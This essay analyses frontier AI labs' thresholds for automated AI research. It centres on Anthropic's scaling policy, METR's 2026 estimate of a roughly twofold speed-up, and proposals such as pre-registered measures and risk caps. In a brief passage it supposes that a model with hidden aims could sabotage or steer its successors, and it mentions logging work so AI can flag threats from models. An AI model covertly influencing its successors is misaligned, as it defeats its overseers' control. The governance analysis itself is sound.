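Company frameworks name a dangerous ability, provide some way of checking for it, and set out what the company will do once a model has it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's response includes filtering dangerous requests, controlling which users may bypass the filters, paying people who find ways around the filters, and securing the model's weights.

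The evaluation is the vaguest part. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, fixed some details in advance, including a sixfold safety buffer. The company dropped them in October 2024 because specific testing methods went out of date, and it now asks for a reasoned argument about each risk. This avoids obsolete tests, but it lets two people read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

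Anthropic has also loosened its response to crossing a threshold. Under the first policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones will set the pace. That argument has some merit, but crossing a threshold no longer halts development or deployment by itself.

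### Three companies' thresholds for automated research

Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's current threshold for automated research. The first is that a model could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", when "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic has to compare the current pace both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

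Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so models effectively scale up ninefold. At double the pace, they would scale up about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind place the threshold elsewhere. The table gives OpenAI's "critical" level from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's levels from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

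| Company | Test based on pace | Test based on replacing people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, with automation plausibly a large part of the cause | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A research agent better than human scientists |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

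If AI doubled a company's pace, the company would meet Anthropic's test but fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's test has no number, so the company would have to judge for itself. OpenAI also has a lower level, "high", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model would probably reach that level well before it doubled the company's pace.

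Anthropic has often changed its threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and, in March 2025, split it into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically faster scaling. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold again in April and July. In the notes to the July version, it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

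It is hard to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, partly because people disagree about what it is meant to mark. Anthropic wants it to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps to improve AI, while others use it only when the feedback is strong. By the looser definition, every large AI company crossed the threshold some time ago.

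### METR's assessment

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

METR's staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items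 it considered too sensitive.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the main published support for METR's overall estimate that progress was about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

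The unreleased models affect this result considerably. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of the unreleased models, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

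METR guessed that AI currently accounts for 80% of the speed-up, but other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. People still directed the research and AI mostly assisted, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

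METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, which the company heavily redacted. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help other developers go faster. The second reason is a good one, but a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could also give it, and only METR could tell the two cases apart.

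### How Anthropic changed its answer

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 (for models as of 15 July) |
| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met it, judging by what it expects from future models |

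The August answer was closer than it appeared in the public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From one of the private indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, which means a company makes 11 days less than two years of progress in one year.

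In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

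By November opinion had changed. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi). She relied on her colleagues' report and did not do the assessment herself. McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood.

Five days later Anthropic said in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. The company was judging by its general pace of progress and by the models it expected to build, not by the performance of the models it already had. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. This answer is compatible with the one for Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, which concerned a single model rather than the trend.

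Anthropic was right to count expectations. Benchmark scores show how productive research was some months ago, and the company had admitted in its 2 November filing that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check its forecasts, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted METR's account of them. The setting may also have influenced the decision, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk generously that it does not have when writing a risk report.

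The consequences so far are modest. Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold. The company also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or models. It would have to delay development only in special cases, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model.

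Anthropic separately postponed its next large pretraining run from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can confirm when the run starts. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that there was no delay.

### Why the same evidence supports different verdicts

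METR measured the speed-up against Anthropic's pace of progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. If a normal pace without AI is 20% faster than this baseline, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But if AI was already helping in 2025 and the pace without it would have been 10% slower than the baseline, the speed-up rises to 2.1 and Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

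Under Anthropic's policy, the baseline is the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. Epoch AI attributes an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which humans invented, so a strict reader might use the faster period after they arrived as the baseline.

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the same index, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would fit Benjamin Todd's earlier suggestion, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that a jump in the spring may simply have been Anthropic catching up after being behind on the index.

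METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, not 80% of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI contributed about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. The current pace is only 1.6 times that, so on METR's central figures Anthropic had not yet doubled the pace it would expect without AI. With the same 80% share, doubling that pace would require an overall speed-up of about 2.7, which is near the top of METR's range.

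This calculation is rough, because the effects of AI and other causes may multiply rather than add. It also uses only what METR observed, whereas Anthropic based its decision on what Anthropic expected. But it shows that "about twice as fast" and "twice as fast because of AI" are different claims, and the policy's wording seems to require something close to the second.

The best way to settle the cause would be an experiment in which some researchers work without AI. METR ran one with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down by 20%. But a comparison group becomes harder to find as people depend more on AI. When METR tried again from August 2025, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI.

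The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can check. Progress may have sped up less on messy tasks, such as choosing which research question is worth a month's work. METR gives this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, but also notes that the index has sometimes underestimated growth in real-world impact. Anthropic's policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without specifying how much weight messy tasks should get.

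Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on each risk report. The officer is McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Both men have a large stake in the company, and both have publicly warned about the speed of AI progress, so it is hard to guess which way any bias would go. METR is more independent, but it had internal disagreements about the evidence and depends on companies for continued access.

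### Signals from inside the companies

Other measures of automation vary even more. In an essay on AI building itself, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In informal polls, staff with access to its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

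A large speed-up in one part of a job can have a small effect on the whole. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If coding took half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, their overall work is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double their overall speed. Readers of a forum post by METR's Thomas Kwa about the eightfold figure argued that if the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, code output could not have more than doubled either. Engineers must therefore be using some of the extra code differently. One reader described testing many more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

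Anthropic also tests how well models could stand in for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. These scores are not the share of staff that a model could replace. By another of the company's measures, Claude leads 26% of its AI research work. OpenAI measures how often agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. In October, they completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours.

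| Evidence | Has the company reached Anthropic's threshold? |
|---|---|
| Benchmark growth, 1.9 times the old pace | Just short, but the interval includes 2 |
| The same index with all developers' models, 1.4 times | No |
| Benchmark growth compared with the estimated pace without AI, about 1.6 times | No |
| Staff estimates of 12 times the productivity | Yes, if productivity were the same as pace |
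| Claude leads 26% of research work | Not by replacing researchers; no information about pace |
| OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Not by replacing researchers; no information about pace |
| Anthropic's forecasts for future models | Yes |

The measures based on shares of work show automation earliest, since a company can watch them rise month by month, but they are poor evidence of how fast research is moving. Claude could lead a quarter of the research and speed it up very little if people kept the hardest quarter for themselves and that part determined how long the research took.

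### Settling the questions in advance

Most of this disagreement was avoidable. Before it has any results, a company could publish which index, models, baseline period and method of analysis it will use. Its choices would be imperfect, but nobody could then pick the version that gives the answer they prefer. If the index saturates, the company could switch to a new one after running both side by side for a while.

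Anthropic's July 2026 revision shows why the timing matters. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which the August report assessed the company's models. The company clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if slower growth in computing power would have halved the pace of progress but AI doubled it again, the overall pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not count as crossed.

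That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement. But AI would produce half of the progress in this example, and a model with hidden aims would have many chances to influence its successors. A company therefore needs a separate threshold for how heavily its research depends on AI. Anthropic has one for models that staff rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. That threshold may deserve more attention than the dispute about doubling.

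An early-warning threshold would give Anthropic time to prepare. The company acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it sets none for automated research. If it had set one at a speed-up of 1.5, it would have reached it in September, when it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could then have started the slowest work, such as protecting its weights from theft, about seven weeks before it declared the actual threshold met.

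The framework should also name a judge who is independent of the company selling the model. An outside evaluator with METR's level of access could decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the company could publish its reasons if it disagreed. The evaluator would need a guaranteed right to publish its finding, the uncertainty range and a description of anything missing. METR had most of these rights under its agreement with Anthropic. But Anthropic's policy automatically requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company has already judged to be past the threshold. Before that judgement, the policy requires a review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, and that review may be private. A routine public review would be more useful before the company decides.

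Finally, somebody has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If an unnecessary response causes a loss of *C* and a missed crossing causes a loss of *L*, responding has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a crossing is higher than C ÷ (C + L). If missing a crossing would be ten times as bad as responding needlessly, the company should respond once the probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

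If METR's interval for the benchmark speed-up is read loosely as a range of probabilities, there is a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Under this rule, Anthropic should have responded without waiting to settle whether the figure was 1.9 or 2.1. An indefinite halt is a far greater burden than extra security, so it should require a higher probability that the threshold has been crossed.

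### Capping the estimated risk

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests capping the estimated risk from a company's work, for example at about 1% a month, instead of setting a capability threshold. Under a cap, nobody has to decide whether a model has a particular ability, because doubt about it becomes part of the estimate.

Suppose that assessors estimate a 40% chance that a company has crossed its threshold for automated research. They put the monthly risk at 2% if it has and 0.2% if it has not. The combined estimate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.2% = 0.92%, just under the cap. If new evidence raises the chance of a crossing to 50%, the estimate becomes 1.1% and the company has to slow down or improve its safeguards. Safeguards that halve the risk in both cases would lower the estimate to 0.55%. They would not affect whether the company had crossed a capability threshold,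 because they don't change what the model can do.

The example cap of 1% a month is high, because a company that stayed at it would create a risk of about 11% over a year and 30% over three years. A regulator could choose a lower figure, but assessors would find it harder to tell whether a company met it, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes to help them distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. The 2% and 0.2% in the example are invented. Assessors who could not agree whether progress had doubled would probably disagree much more about the risk.

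A cap therefore works better as a second step. A rule could require a company to commission risk estimates from several independent assessors once the speed-up reached 1.5, and the cap would then determine whether the company may continue. If the estimates ran from 0.1% to 3%, the company would have to slow down until it had stronger evidence or stronger safeguards, unless the rule let it choose the assessor with the lowest estimate.
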